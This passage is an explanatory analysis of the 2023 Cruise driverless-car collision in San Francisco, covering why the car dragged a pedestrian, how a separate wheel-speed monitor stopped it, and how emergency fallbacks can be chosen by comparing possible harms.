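Waiting was the wrong fallback for some of Waymo's cars, but moving can be far worse. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published an analysis of the collision by the engineering firm Exponent that times the events almost to the hundredth of a second.

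| Seconds after the car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the car's lane |
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a first stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her. The second movement was a separate failure. Cruise's software based the car's response to a collision on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car stayed where it was after some collisions and pulled over after others to avoid blocking traffic.

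The software located the impact using the tracked positions of objects just before the collision. The pedestrian was lying on the ground, and the car's lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore made the milder response, pulling over to the outermost lane.

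The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop. The car might have stayed still if either the map label or the car's estimate of the impact's location had been correct.

One precaution did work as intended. The software had trouble recognising the pedestrian as a person, but this did not affect its response because it treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person. Cruise had not chosen a similarly cautious response for when the software was unsure where the impact had occurred.

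A monitor that did not use the tracked positions finally stopped the car. The left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, and when the difference had built up enough, the software treated it as a fault and stopped the car immediately. The monitor had not detected a person, but it used different evidence from the collision software, so the same error did not affect it. It was also slow, taking four seconds from when the car moved off. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

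Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers all 950 copies of the driving system and describes a software update that would have kept the car still. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision was between about 5% and 39%, so ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the fault in advance. Cruise also stopped all service by pausing its whole driverless fleet.

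### What a fallback takes for granted

A driverless car can safely pull over if the path is clear and nobody is under the car, and it can safely wait for help if help comes soon and the car isn't in anyone's way. Each fallback therefore needs its own contract stating the conditions that make it safe, and the event that triggers the fallback may already have violated those conditions. A collision makes it more likely that someone is under the car, and a blackout makes it more likely that the remote operators are busy.

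A system can allow for this by comparing the possible harms instead of acting on the most likely explanation. Suppose that staying in the lane after a collision does 1 unit of harm, by blocking traffic and risking another crash, and that pulling over does none unless someone is under the car, in which case it does 1,000. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that someone is there is below 0.1%. Even if a side impact is by far the most likely explanation, it may not be certain enough to justify pulling over. The drawback is that the car will often block a lane after a harmless bump.

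Some fallbacks don't work when the system needs them, like the broken abort command in Anthropic's exercise with Claude Opus 4.6. The only way to find such faults early is to trigger the fallback on purpose, under the conditions that would make it necessary. SFMTA wants regulators to require this of driverless-car companies. The companies would test their emergency plans in joint exercises with the city, including on the road if the city requests it, and larger fleets would face stricter requirements.
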